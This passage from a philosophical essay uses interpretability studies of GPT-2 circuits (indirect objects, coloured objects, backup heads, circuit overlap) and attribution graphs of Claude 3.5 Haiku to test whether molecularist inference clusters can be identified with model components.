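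It is unlikely that a memorised list took over from a rule here, the possibility raised in the earlier discussion of backup states. The 5 per cent is an average over sentences with randomly chosen names, and most of the backup heads copy names by attending to them, as the name movers do. The backup heads seem to provide another general way of doing the last step, though nobody has shown that it works outside the templates.

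It is less clear why a model would have backup heads. Wang and colleagues suggest dropout as the reason, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns not to rely on any one of them. But backup heads have also been reported in GPT-Neo, which a commenter in the forum discussion *Understand IOI in GPT-Neo* takes to have been trained without dropout. The commenter suggests that such heads may have other main functions and happen to be useful for this task. One of Wang and colleagues' results fits this suggestion. When a random sequence of tokens is repeated, most of the backup heads promote the correct next token, so they also have a function outside this task.

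*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) calls this the first known example of self-repair and attributes part of it to the negative heads.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

The backup heads made Wang and colleagues doubt that good performance was enough to validate a circuit. They proposed three criteria, all based on the average logit difference. If $C$ is a circuit and $C(X)$ is its output on sentence $X$ when every head outside it is replaced by its average, then

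$$F(C) = \mathbb{E}_X\,[\,f(C(X);X)\,]$$

where $f$ is the logit difference. $F(M)$ is the same quantity for the whole model $M$, which is 3.56.

**Faithfulness** requires the circuit to perform like the model, so $|F(M)-F(C)|$ should be small. For the 26 heads it is 0.46, which means the circuit achieves 87 per cent of the model's score. Variengien, one of the paper's authors, has since written that a stricter test gives a result that conflicts with the 87 per cent figure, in part because it uses resample ablation, which is more destructive here than mean ablation. Wang and colleagues also left all the MLPs running. When they knocked out every MLP after the first layer, the model's logit difference dropped to −1.1, so the 26 heads cannot do the task on their own.

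Wang and colleagues also tested a naive circuit of 13 heads, which left out the backup heads, the negative heads and a few of the less clear-cut early heads. It was no less faithful than the larger circuit, differing from the model by only 0.1. This is probably partly because faithfulness measures a net result, so leaving out heads that help can offset leaving out heads that hinder.

**Completeness** requires the circuit to keep resembling the model when both suffer the same damage. For every subset $K$ of the circuit's heads,

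$$|F(C\setminus K)-F(M\setminus K)|$$

should be small. Wang and colleagues motivate this with an imaginary model that has two identical circuits, either of which is enough for the task. A researcher who finds only one has a perfectly faithful account. But if that circuit is removed from both sides, nothing is left of the researcher's account while the model still does the task.

The 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, too many to test, so *Interpretability in the Wild* sampled them in three ways: removing heads at random, removing whole classes, and using a greedy search that added heads to $K$ one at a time to make the mismatch as large as possible. The first two methods produced only small mismatches for the full circuit. The naive circuit failed both tests because the model could compensate for removals that the circuit could not. But the greedy search found mismatches of up to 3.09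 for the full circuit, or 87 per cent of the model's original score, and similarly large ones for the naive circuit.

One of the sets the search found consists of two name movers, two induction heads and a previous-token head. When such a set is removed from both the circuit and the full model, the two differ only in the model's heads outside the circuit's 26, so some of those outside heads must matter a good deal. Wang and colleagues could not say what those heads do, because the removed sets mixed heads from several classes and had no obvious interpretation. Adding the backup heads and the other omitted heads improved the account under simple removals, but not under the worst removals they could find.

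**Minimality** requires every head to earn its place. For each head $v$ in the circuit there should be some set $K$ of other heads such that

$$|F(C\setminus(K\cup\{v\}))-F(C\setminus K)|$$

is large. In other words, removing $v$ must make a difference at least once $K$ is gone. Every head passed, in the sense that each changed the score by at least 1 per cent of the model's original 3.56. That is a low bar, and two of the backup heads only just cleared it.

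The formula also uses the absolute value, so a head can pass because removing it improves the circuit's performance. This is appropriate for the negative heads, since removing both raised the circuit's score to 4.07. Name mover 9.6 passed in the same way, which is more surprising. With heads 9.9 and 10.0 already removed, removing 9.6 raised the score from 1.91 to 2.11.

These tests are also close to the experiment needed for the toy language, in which the experimenter destroys a state and its backup together.

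| Heads removed from the circuit | Circuit's logit difference |
|---|---|
| None | 2.62 |
| The three name movers | 2.11 |
| The name movers and four backup heads (10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10) | 1.37 |
| The name movers and six backup heads (also 9.7, 11.2) | 0.81 |

The intact circuit scores 2.62 here, not the 3.10 that the faithfulness result implies, so the scores here are best compared only with one another. Removing the name movers lowered the score by about a fifth, so the ability seemed to survive without them. Removing six backup heads as well brought the total fall to about 70 per cent, which means the ability was largely lost.

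### How much of an inference this is

In one version of their abstract, Wang and colleagues say that the task requires logical reasoning, and it does look like an inference. Mary and John went to the store and John gave a drink to someone, so Mary presumably received it. The conclusion doesn't strictly follow, since John might have given the drink to the shopkeeper, but a reader would draw it.

The mechanism has little to do with giving, though. Two of the 15 templates don't contain the word "give", and end with one person saying something to the other after an argument. The circuit uses only the fact that one name occurs twice. Wang and colleagues misled the model by inserting an irrelevant sentence, such as "Mary had a good day", just before the sentence about the gift, so that both names occurred twice. A system that kept track of who gave and who could receive should be unaffected, but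 the model preferred the wrong name in 23 per cent of such cases, compared with 0.7 per cent normally. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the model preferred the wrong name in 0.4 per cent of cases, so the extra length was not the cause.

The model still preferred the right name in about three quarters of the misleading cases, and Wang and colleagues don't fully understand how. But the circuit seems to select an unrepeated name, and so to identify the recipient only in sentences of a certain form. No molecularist would count that step among the inferences that fix the meaning of "give", "Mary" or any other word, so the case isn't an example of an inference cluster. It does show how hard it can be to draw a boundary around the mechanism for a regular, inference-like transition, and a mechanism leading from "kill" to "die" could raise the same difficulty.

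### Whether backup heads belong inside the boundary

Philosophers of causation call this kind of case pre-emption. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. Her throw pre-empts Billy's, which would have broken the bottle if she had not thrown. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, classifies backup heads as pre-emption and distinguishes it from overdetermination, in which both rocks strike the bottle together and either alone would have broken it. He points out that ablating components one at a time will not reveal a pre-empted cause, because it has no effect until the first cause is gone.

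Whether the indirect-object circuit includes the backup heads depends on whether we want to explain only what produced the output, or also what would have helped produce it if the main heads had failed. Similarly, Suzy's rock is what broke the bottle, but an explanation of why the bottle was bound to break has to mention Billy's rock too.

Suppose the boundary encloses only the heads that are active when the intact model completes the sentence. It then contains 18 heads, including the name movers but not the backup heads. This boundary follows the actual flow of information, but it fails the requirement that a boundary should hold under intervention. When three heads inside it are removed, heads outside it take over the task, and performance drops by only 5 per cent. The boundary is also not perfectly sharp, since some of the backup heads contribute slightly even in the intact model.

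If the boundary instead encloses the heads that would be active if others failed, the backup heads are inside. Wang and colleagues' criteria lead to this boundary, because completeness compares the circuit with the model when the same heads are knocked out of both, and the backup heads pass the minimality test only in a circuit that has already lost its name movers. But it is hard to say where to stop adding heads. The eight backup heads are those that exceeded a threshold of 2 per cent after one particular knockout. The greedy search shows that heads beyond the 26 become important after other knockouts, and any larger circuit would need to be tested in the same way. This resembles the holist's claim that if some inferential connections count towards meaning, all of them do. The evidence doesn't support including every head, because random knockouts and knockouts of whole classes revealed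 no large omissions, but it doesn't provide a principled stopping point either.

Molecularism does not determine which boundary to use. It requires a speaker to be ready to make certain inferences. If readiness is what matters, anything that would sustain an inference seems relevant, including a mechanism that has never operated. Evans, however, required a state that causes the speaker's whole pattern of responses, and a backup that has never operated has caused none of them. The transition from premise to conclusion is the same on both accounts, so a molecularist who identifies the cluster with the inferences can leave the choice open. One who identifies it with a set of heads must choose, because the two criteria pick out different sets.

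Even after choosing a criterion, we could not sort every compensating head into "active" or "would be active". The negative heads were already active before the knockout, so both criteria include them, and part of the compensation came from their opposing the right name less. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that compensation generally works this way, because heads that already oppose the main signal have less to oppose when it is removed. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* reports nearly disjoint circuits for this same task, which is a further difficulty for both criteria.

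## The same heads on a second task: coloured objects

A circuit's boundary is also hard to draw if its heads contribute to other tasks. Merullo and colleagues examined this by comparing the indirect-object circuit with the circuit for a task about coloured objects. They used GPT-2 medium, which has 384 heads, because GPT-2 small did poorly on the coloured-objects task.

### The task and its circuit

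Each prompt opens with a solved example. In one prompt, a table holds an orange textbook, a red puzzle and a purple cup, and the answer to a question about the textbook's colour is "Orange". A second table holds "a blue pencil, a black necklace, and a yellow lighter". The final question is what colour the pencil is, and the prompt stops just before the answer. Merullo and colleagues generated 1,000 of these prompts from 17 kinds of object and eight colours. For path patching, they also made 1,000 variants that differed only in which object the question was about.

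GPT-2 medium always answered with one of the three colours on the second table, but it chose the right one only 49.6 per cent of the time, when guessing would score 33 per cent. On the indirect-object task, by contrast, it preferred the right name in all 1,000 examples. Merullo and colleagues worked backwards from the logits, as Wang and colleagues had done, and found a procedure with three steps:

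1. Duplicate-token and induction heads register, at the second "pencil", that the word has occurred before.
2. Content-gatherer heads (mainly 11.6, 11.7 and 12.15) attend from the end of the prompt to the question, especially to "pencil", and pass on which object it is about.
3. Mover heads attend to the colour words and copy the one that gets most of their attention.

The indirect-object circuit has much the same structure, except that inhibition heads do the middle step. The repetition of "John" steers the mover heads away from "John" in that task, whereas the repetition of "pencil" steers them towards the pencil's colour in this one. To test the content gatherers, Merullo and colleagues blocked those heads from attending to the question. Accuracy fell to 35 per cent, close to guessing. When they instead blocked randomly chosen heads in the same layers, accuracy was 49.9 per cent on average.

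### What the 78 per cent measures

For each task, Merullo and colleagues kept the top 2 per cent of heads at each stage of path patching, which is about eight heads per stage. They report that the circuits share 25 of 32 heads, or 78 per cent. Of the other seven, three inhibition heads and a negative mover head are only in the indirect-object circuit, and the three content gatherers are only in the coloured-objects circuit. The 32 therefore seems to be the total number of distinct heads across both circuits. The overlap would be nearly 90 per cent of either circuit alone.

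Merullo and colleagues chose 2 per cent, the smallest cut-off that captured the heads they had identified for both tasks. A different cut-off would give a different figure for the overlap. A head that ranks eighth in importance on one task and ninth on the other counts as unshared if we keep the top eight heads, but as shared if we keep the top nine. A looser cut-off can also reduce the overlap by letting in heads that matter to only one task. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) found something like this for neurons that do arithmetic in symbols, computer code and word problems. As the circuits grew, the overlap between the three formats rose to a peak and then fell.

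The method for finding circuits matters at least as much. Li and Subramani applied two automated methods to the same models and tasks, and measured overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. Two circuits for the same task found by different methods had an average index of only 0.23, while circuits for two different tasks found by one of those methods had an index of 0.56. Merullo and colleagues acknowledge that they have no exact way to quantify overlap.

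They also chose the task because it seemed to need a similar strategy. The 78 per cent is therefore evidence that two tasks that look different can share most of their heads, but it is not an estimate of how much two tasks usually share.

### Making the inhibition heads useful

The inhibition heads are active on the coloured-objects task, although they are not part of its circuit. They attend to the answer in the solved example and to all three colours on the second table, including the correct one, so their output does not help the mover heads select it. When Merullo and colleagues patched in these heads' outputs from another prompt, the logit difference improved by 1 to 3 per cent. The negative mover head, 19.1, typically gives the colour words less than 5 per cent of its attention.

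The researchers then forced the three inhibition heads and the negative head to split their attention equally between the two wrong colours.

| Heads forced to attend to the wrong colours | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 49.6% |
| Negative mover head only | 78.1% |
| Three inhibition heads only | 81.5% |
| All four | 93.7% |

The intervention introduced no new mistakes. But the researchers had to know the right answer to set where the heads attended, so the 93.7 per cent does not measure an ability the model has on its own. The gain from the negative head is unsurprising, because that head lowers the score of whatever it attends to.

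The inhibition heads are more informative because they act mainly through the movers. Intervening on them made the movers pay less attention to the wrong colours and roughly tripled the movers' contribution to the right answer. The connection from inhibition heads to movers therefore works for colours as well as names, though the model normally makes little use of it on this task. Merullo and colleagues speculate that information about which object the question concerns arrives too late for the inhibition heads, which are in layers 12 and 13.

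The inhibition heads are active on the coloured-objects prompts and have working connections to the mover heads, but they are not part of the circuit because they attend to the wrong mixture of words. This complicates the idea of circuit membership, because it depends on what helps with these prompts as well as on how the model is built.

### Tasks with little overlap

The high overlap would mean little if every pair of circuits shared most of its heads. Merullo and colleagues' main contrast is the greater-than task, in which a model continues "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32. They report that the circuit for this task in GPT-2 small shares essentially no heads or behaviours with the indirect-object circuit. They found a little overlap in GPT-2 medium.

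They also looked at prompts that don't contain the answer, such as "The capital of France is", and made a preliminary comparison of the two original tasks in larger versions of GPT-2.

| Comparison | Model | Shared components |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects and coloured objects | GPT-2 medium | 25 of 32 |
| Greater-than and indirect objects | GPT-2 medium | 3 of the 18 for greater-than |
| Greater-than and coloured objects | GPT-2 medium | 4 of the 18 for greater-than |
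| Capitals and both original tasks | GPT-2 medium | 4 of the 16 for capitals |
| Indirect objects and coloured objects | GPT-2 large | 5 of the top 10 heads |
| Indirect objects and coloured objects | GPT-2 XL | None of the top 10 heads |

The greater-than and capitals circuits include MLPs, and the table gives the overlap as a share of those circuits alone. If we count the greater-than overlaps in the same way as the 25 of 32, they fall to roughly 7 and 10 per cent. The greater-than circuit shares three induction heads and, with the coloured-objects circuit, one mover head. MLPs do most of its numerical comparison. The four heads that the capitals circuit shares are all movers. They attend to "France" and promote "Paris", after early MLPs have added information about the country at that position.

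In GPT-2 XL, the same functions appear in both tasks even though the top heads differ. Of the ten leading indirect-object heads, four also act as movers on the coloured-objects task and one as a negative mover. Merullo and colleagues suggest that larger models have more paths through the network, so two tasks are less likely to rely most on exactly the same heads.

### Combining circuits and building a vocabulary of them

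If models reuse parts, researchers may be able to combine those parts. In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2025) trained a transformer with about 58 million parameters on ten operations on strings of symbols. For example, "copy" returns the string unchanged, "echo" repeats its last symbol, "repeat" gives the whole string twice, and "reverse" returns it backwards. For each operation, they learned a mask that marks which activations to keep, and they mean-ablated the rest. They trained each mask to match the full model's output while keeping few activations.

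Most pairs of circuits had a Jaccard index between 0.20 and 0.30. The highest values, 0.36 to 0.42, were among "reverse", "swap" (which exchanges the first and last symbols) and "shift" (which moves the first symbol to the end). Yet these circuits did worse on other operations than circuits with less overlap, so sharing components evidently doesn't ensure that circuits can perform each other's operations. This ability also isn't always mutual. The "repeat" circuit copied strings with 90 per cent accuracy, but the "copy" circuit could not repeat them, although copying twice would be enough.

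Mondorf and colleagues then took unions of circuits, keeping every activation that either mask kept. Neither the "repeat" circuit nor the "reverse" circuit could do "echo", but their union did it with 78 per cent accuracy. Part of the gain might come from restoring more of a model that can already do "echo". But adding components sometimes lowered accuracy. The "reverse" circuit reversed strings with up to 96 per cent accuracy, while its union with the "swap" circuit did so with only 45 per cent. Mondorf and colleagues suggest that a union moves the model's activations between those of the two circuits, which can happen to suit a third operation. If so, the parts interact, and we can't work out what a union will do by adding up what each circuit does alone.

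He, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Global-level Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried to build a reusable vocabulary of modular circuits, each consisting of a small subgraph and a description of its function. They proposed five criteria for such a vocabulary:

- **Consistency:** a module keeps the same function across tasks.
- **Locality:** its parts are close together in the network and in function.
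- **Reusability:** it occurs in the circuits of many tasks.
- **Composability:** connected modules perform a logical combination of their functions.
- **Globality:** the vocabulary stays small.

Their method, ModCirc, finds circuits for several tasks, takes the parts that pairs of circuits share, and trains another network to divide these parts into modules. A language model then describes each module based on the words that activate it most. They built one vocabulary of modules from four medical tasks in Med-LLaMA, a medical language model with eight billion parameters, and tested it on four others. On average, a module occurred in 32% to 37% of the task circuits, compared with at most 21% for the simpler methods they tried.

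Consistency matters more to a molecularist, and ModCirc scored no better on it overall than the methods it was compared with. Its scores ranged from 0.26 to 0.40, where 1 would mean that a module's descriptions agreed across all tasks. Choosing modules at random gave 0.26 to 0.37. So the same components recurred, but there is little evidence that they did the same thing each time.

He and colleagues also built a vocabulary for GPT-2 small from four language tasks and applied it to two new ones. It recovered 23 of the 25 components they counted in the indirect-object circuit, and seven of the eight in a circuit for forming acronyms. Some of the functional descriptions are vague, though. One module, containing two name movers and an inhibition head, is described as "extracting and assessing contextual relevance", which would fit many mechanisms.

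### Overlap in larger models

Several papers from 2026 report limited overlap in larger models. *Weight Patching* (2026) compared the most important heads and neurons for six instruction-following tasks in Llama models with 8 and 13 billion parameters, and found that very few served all or most of the tasks. The paper still argues that the tasks share one general mechanism, which different components carry out for each task. This resembles the result for GPT-2 XL.

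Even a small overlap between circuits can be informative. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) compared how 13 models solve arithmetic problems in digits and in words. For the most important 1 per cent of units, the Jaccard index between the digit and verbal circuits averaged 0.145 in English, 0.078 in Spanish and 0.069 in Italian. Median accuracy fell in the same order, from 87 per cent with digits to 36 per cent in English, 18 per cent in Spanish and 7 per cent in Italian. Models with more overlap also tended to do better on verbal problems in English (a correlation of 0.75) and Spanish (0.58), but the trend for Italian was not statistically significant. This evidence is only correlational, but we would expect it if models do well on verbal problems partly by using the mechanism they use for digits.

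Evidence also suggests that circuits that look different can share a core. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) studied heads that lead models to reuse material from the prompt. Searches on different relations between words found different sets of heads, but the sets repeatedly contained a component that transferred to other relations.

Li and Subramani give the main reason to be cautious about inferring a shared algorithm from shared components. They compared circuits for six tasks in five models with up to four billion parameters. When the components were heads and whole MLP blocks, ablating a task's own circuit lowered that task's accuracy by only 0.7 or 5.4 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit, depending on how they found the circuits. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits shared 17 components, 14 of which were MLP blocks. One of the three shared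 heads attended mostly to the start of the text. Two circuits may therefore share a component because the tasks use the same algorithm, or only because the model needs that component for almost everything.

This objection is weaker against Merullo and colleagues than against studies that only count components, because they gave evidence of what the shared heads do and the greater-than circuit used few of those heads. But both of their main tasks end by copying a word from the prompt, so the shared mover heads may only reflect a shared way of producing answers. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) acknowledges a similar problem with its own comparison, in which both tasks ended in yes or no. It also warns against assuming that components will or won't be reused in a new setting.

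### From overlapping circuits to a single cluster

Reuse suggests an argument against identifying inference clusters with circuits. In a hypothetical example, a model uses four heads for each of three inferences.

| Inference | Heads |
|---|---|
| From "Brutus killed Caesar" to "Caesar died" | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| From "John gave Mary a drink" to "Mary has a drink" | 3, 4, 5, 6 |
| From "Tom is a bachelor" to "Tom is unmarried" | 5, 6, 7, 8 |

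Heads 3 and 4 find the person whom an action affects, and heads 5 and 6 put the conclusion in the present tense. Suppose also that two circuits count as the same cluster if they share at least half their heads. The circuits for "kill" and "give" are then the same cluster, and so are those for "give" and "bachelor". Since sameness is transitive, those for "kill" and "bachelor" must be the same cluster too, although they share no heads. With enough inferences, chains like this could join every word's circuit into one cluster, which would be a physical version of holism. Requiring more overlap would not prevent this, because a longer chain of more similar circuits could still connect "kill" with "bachelor".

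Real circuits are linked in this way. The greater-than circuit shares a mover head with the coloured-objects circuit, which shares 25 heads with the indirect-object circuit. In Llama-3.2-3B, some components are common to all six tasks, so no chain is needed.

A molecularist could reply that two clusters are the same only if they contain exactly the same heads, so circuits that only partly overlap would be different clusters. This blocks the chain, but it has serious drawbacks. Moving a cut-off from 2 to 3 per cent could replace one cluster with another. GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium could not share a cluster, since they have no heads in common, and neither could two people, since they have no neurons in common. Molecularism would then lose what made it attractive, which was that people with different beliefs could mean the same thing by a word.

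### Roles and wiring

The better reply is to identify a cluster by what its parts do and how they connect. On this view, the cluster for "kill" is whatever takes the model from "x killed y" to "y died". It doesn't matter that heads 3 and 4 also help with "give", because they take their input from different heads in that case. Davies's test likewise allows a causal common factor to have other effects. Different models can also share a cluster identified this way. For example, the four movers in GPT-2 XL can count as playing the same role as those in GPT-2 medium.

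Mohapatra and Bassett (2026), in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, found direct evidence that the same heads can interact differently on different tasks. They gave five models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters three facts about which points in a small network have arrows between them. They kept the facts the same and changed only the question, asking either whether there was a path from A to C through B or whether there was a direct arrow from A to C. To measure influence, they nudged one head's output and recorded the response in later parts of the model. In the smallest model, changing the question more than doubled one head's influence on a later head and reduced its influence on another part of the model by about a fifth.

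In two of the models, Mohapatra and Bassett also edited an early activation so that the model answered about a different fact from the one the prompt asked about. The edit produced the other question's answer on all 512 prompts where the two answers differed. The later heads they tracked now responded mainly to the new fact, and their pattern of influence moved most of the way towards the other question's usual pattern. So identifying the heads involved does not tell us what they are doing on a given occasion. But restoring either of two tracked heads to its original output undid less than 2 per cent of the edit's effect on the answer, so neither head alone accounted for much of the effect. The influence they measured also passes through everything between the two points, so it is not the strength of a single connection.

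If we identify clusters by role, we have to decide how finely to describe the roles. Merullo and colleagues' two circuits have the same structure, and so count as one cluster, if we say that both find a repeated word, use it to choose between candidates and copy the winner, but they count as two if we say that one steers the movers towards a word and the other steers them away. Further evidence suggests that we can't simply read roles off the model. *S^3martCirc* (2026), a method that finds circuits and labels their parts automatically, may label the same part differently on different tasks, because it defines roles relative to a task. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) reports that models with about a billion parameters differ in which heads matter for indirect objects and in which type of attention pattern matters. A role defined by its attention pattern may therefore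 not carry over from one model to another.

The molecularist can choose the level of description by starting from the inferences. If "from 'x killed y' infer 'y died'" belongs to the meaning of "kill", then the relevant role is whatever carries out that inference. This seems a good reply to the argument from overlap. But the inferences then determine where the cluster ends, so we can't use the circuit to discover which inferences fix a word's meaning.

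### Copying heads as rules of inference

The heads that the two tasks share select and pass on information more or less regardless of what it is about, so they do not seem to belong to the meaning of any particular word. The movers in GPT-2 medium copy names in one task and colours in the other, and some also help to produce the names of capital cities. He and colleagues note that head 9.9 in GPT-2 small, one of the name movers, also copies letters when the model forms acronyms.

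They resemble general rules of inference in this respect. Someone who believes "if Caesar was killed then he died" and "Caesar was killed" can conclude "Caesar died" by modus ponens. The same rule takes her from "if Tom is a bachelor then he is unmarried" and "Tom is a bachelor" to "Tom is unmarried", but this doesn't give "kill" and "bachelor" the same meaning. The connection between killing and dying belongs to the meaning of "kill", whereas the rule is part of how she uses that connection. If the shared heads are like the rule, a molecularist can leave them outside every cluster, and the chains of overlap that run through them disappear.

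The comparison with modus ponens is limited, because modus ponens preserves truth, while a mover head will copy the wrong colour if other heads direct it to that one. General rules may also fix the meaning of logical words, as in Block's example of "and". But the mover heads are not good candidates for a cluster that fixes such a meaning, since they do the same work whether or not a particular logical word is present.

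In Merullo and colleagues' comparison, the heads that the two circuits don't share are mostly inhibition heads and content gatherers. Neither type seems to contain connections specific to a word, and the inhibition heads worked on the coloured-objects task once they attended to the right places. Li and Subramani tested more generally whether the unshared parts of a circuit are specific to its task, by ablating only the components that belonged to one task's circuit and not to another's. On five of their six tasks, this hurt the other tasks about as much as the intended one, or more. The exception was addition, where ablating the exclusive components removed 95 per cent of the accuracy, compared with 25 per cent on the other tasks.

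The tasks may explain why no word-specific connection turned up. In both of Merullo and colleagues' main tasks, the answer is already in the prompt, so the model only has to find and copy it. To get from "Brutus killed Caesar" to "Caesar died", a model has to produce a word that is not in the text, which copying alone cannot do. The capitals task is closer to this, and its circuit relies heavily on MLPs, which Merullo and colleagues did not trace in their main comparison. If a model has a connection specific to "kill", it seems more likely to be in the MLPs than in the movers. Li and Subramani did find task-specific circuits of individual MLP neurons, but typically only about 4 per cent of the neurons important for one example were also important in at least half of the examples.

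## Features shared across prompts and languages in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Attention heads may be too large a unit to show a connection specific to one word. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic build circuits from features instead, because heads and whole MLP blocks play many unrelated roles in different texts. Two circuits that share a head need not share any features, and a small group of features might implement the inferences tied to a single word.

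### From neurons to features

Researchers usually attribute the mixed responses of single neurons to superposition. A model has more concepts to represent than neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons, and each neuron helps to represent many concepts. Features are then directions that are not all at right angles to one another. A plane has room for only two directions at right angles, but three arrows 120 degrees apart can represent three features if the model rarely needs more than one at a time. Activating one feature slightly affects others, which is called interference.

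Researchers train a separate network, called a sparse autoencoder, to recover these directions. It takes in activations from one layer of the language model and learns to reproduce them using a hidden layer of thousands or millions of units. Training penalises it for using many units at once, so it learns to describe each activation with only a few. Researchers can often identify what the texts that activate a given unit have in common, and they then treat the unit as a feature. A transcoder has nearly the same design, but it predicts an MLP's output from that MLP's input, so it imitates a step of the computation.

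Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. If $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, the feature activations $a^{\ell}$ and the predicted MLP output $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ are

$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{enc}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,a^{\ell'}$$

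where JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. Their largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model that Anthropic released in October 2024, has 30 million features. On average, 235 of them are active on any one token.

### How an attribution graph works

Replacing the MLPs with the transcoder gives a replacement model that only approximates the original. For a given prompt, Ameisen and colleagues correct it by adding error nodes, which make up for whatever the transcoder got wrong, and by freezing the attention patterns and the rescaling at their values from the original run. The corrected model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt.

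Freezing these parts also makes the direct effect of one feature on another linear. The edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ has the value

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$ and $w_{s\to t}$ is the weight between them. If a "Texas" feature had an activation of 5 and a weight of 0.4 to a "say Austin" feature (invented numbers), it would contribute 2 points to that feature's input. The input is the sum of all such contributions, and the feature becomes active if the sum passes its threshold.

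The result is an attribution graph, whose nodes are features, input tokens, error nodes and possible outputs. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues prune the graph, typically removing nine tenths of the nodes while losing about 20 per cent of the behaviour explained. They then group features by hand. In one graph, they group three features that respond to the word "digital" in different contexts, because only the initial "D" matters to the answer. Such groups therefore reflect the researchers' judgement about the prompt as well as the model's structure.

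The graph describes the replacement model, so conclusions drawn from it about the original model are hypotheses. The researchers test them by inhibiting a group of features in the original model, usually by setting their activations to a negative multiple of the normal value, and checking whether other features and the output change as predicted.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied this method to Haiku. One of their prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". A model could have memorised a similar sentence, or it could work out the state first and then the capital. The graph contains the following steps:

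1. "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features.
2. "Capital" features activate "say a capital" features, which promote the names of capitals in general.
3. The "Texas" and "say a capital" features raise the score of "Austin", both directly and through "say Austin" features.

Inhibiting the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" and "say Austin" features but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named state capitals other than Austin. Inhibiting the "capital" features weakened "say a capital" and left "Texas" largely unchanged.

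The researchers then ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" to find the features for California. When they inhibited the "Texas" features on the Dallas prompt and activated the "California" ones instead, the model answered "Sacramento". The later steps evidently take the state as an input and can work with a different one. Similar swaps worked for places that are not US states, but some needed a stronger intervention.

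This is close to Davies's test of revision, since changing one intermediate state changed the conclusion in the right way. A fuller test would repeat the swap with Houston, El Paso and other Texan cities to see whether one group of features mediates all the transitions. The graph also contains direct connections from "Dallas" to "Austin", so there is a shortcut alongside the two-step route. Lindsey and colleagues found several parallel routes on almost every prompt they studied. When Haiku names Michael Jordan's sport, for instance, features for Jordan and features that promote sports in general both support "basketball".

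### Addition outside written sums

A molecularist also needs the same mechanism to operate wherever the same inference is required. The best example in Haiku is addition. To add 36 and 59, the model estimates the size of the answer (about 92) along one route and computes its last digit along another. The last digit depends on features that Ameisen and colleagues compare to entries in a lookup table, including one for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. This feature promotes answers ending in 5, and the two routes together give 95.

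The model needs such intermediate features because a single feature can only add up its inputs and apply a threshold. Let $f(x,y)$ be a feature's input for the sum $x+y$. Since the numbers contribute separately,

$$f(1,4) + f(2,3) = f(1,3) + f(2,4)$$

Suppose the feature's threshold is zero. If the feature is active for both 1+4 and 2+3, the left side is positive, so at least one term on the right must be positive. A one-step feature that is active whenever the sum is 5 would therefore also be active for 1+3 or 2+4.

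Lindsey and colleagues found the same 6-plus-9 feature active in texts with no written sum. In a table of astronomical observations, one period began at minute 6, and earlier periods had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the next number was likely to be 45. In a list of academic references, the feature was active just before the year of an article in volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal was founded in 1960, so the year for volume 36 is 1959 plus 36, or 1995. Replacing the feature with the one for 9 plus 9 changed the predicted year to 1998, as expected if the model was using the feature to add.

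This is the kind of reuse that Davies's test requires. Journal references and observation tables look like different tasks, but both require addition, and the feature is specific to one kind of addition. Its effect also varies with what the rest of the prompt requires, so a role in an inference need not be a fixed effect on the output. For example, in the expression (4 + 5) * 3, features for 4 plus 5 push the model towards saying "9", but they also feed into the steps that lead to the correct answer, 27.

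### The opposite of "small" in three languages

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. This test is closer to word meaning than any of the head-level experiments, because a molecularist could reasonably hold that understanding "small" requires knowing that it contrasts with "large".

The three graphs have a similar structure. Features for smallness and for antonyms lead to features for largeness, while other features track the language and select the appropriate word. Of the 27 features in the groups that Lindsey and colleagues labelled multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts. Only 10 of the 27 were influential enough to remain in all three pruned graphs, so the model used many of the same features for each prompt but relied on them to different degrees.

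The researchers changed the operation, the word and the language separately. When they replaced the antonym features with synonym features from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym of "small" in the language it was using. This replacement required about four times the features' normal activation, and the threshold was similar in each language. Replacing the smallness features with features for heat produced the opposite of "hot" in each language. Replacing the features that track the language changed the language of the answer but not its meaning.

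"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" tests how generally features are shared across languages by comparing paragraphs on many topics with their translations, using the Jaccard index of the features active on each pair of texts. Features in the early and late layers were mostly specific to one language, while those in the middle layers were more often shared. The overlap was greater in Haiku than in a smaller model, particularly between Chinese and either English or French. The shared features still often have stronger direct connections to English words than to words in other languages.

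This is somewhat encouraging for molecularists. If "small" and "petit" mean the same, whatever fixes their meaning should not depend on the spelling of either word, and in the middle layers much of it apparently doesn't. But the antonym features are general, since they work for "hot" as well as "small". The link to "large" rather than "cold" is specific to "small", and the graph does not explain it. According to Lindsey and colleagues, the antonym features seem to produce "large" by changing where attention heads attend, which their method cannot trace.

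### Limits of the graphs

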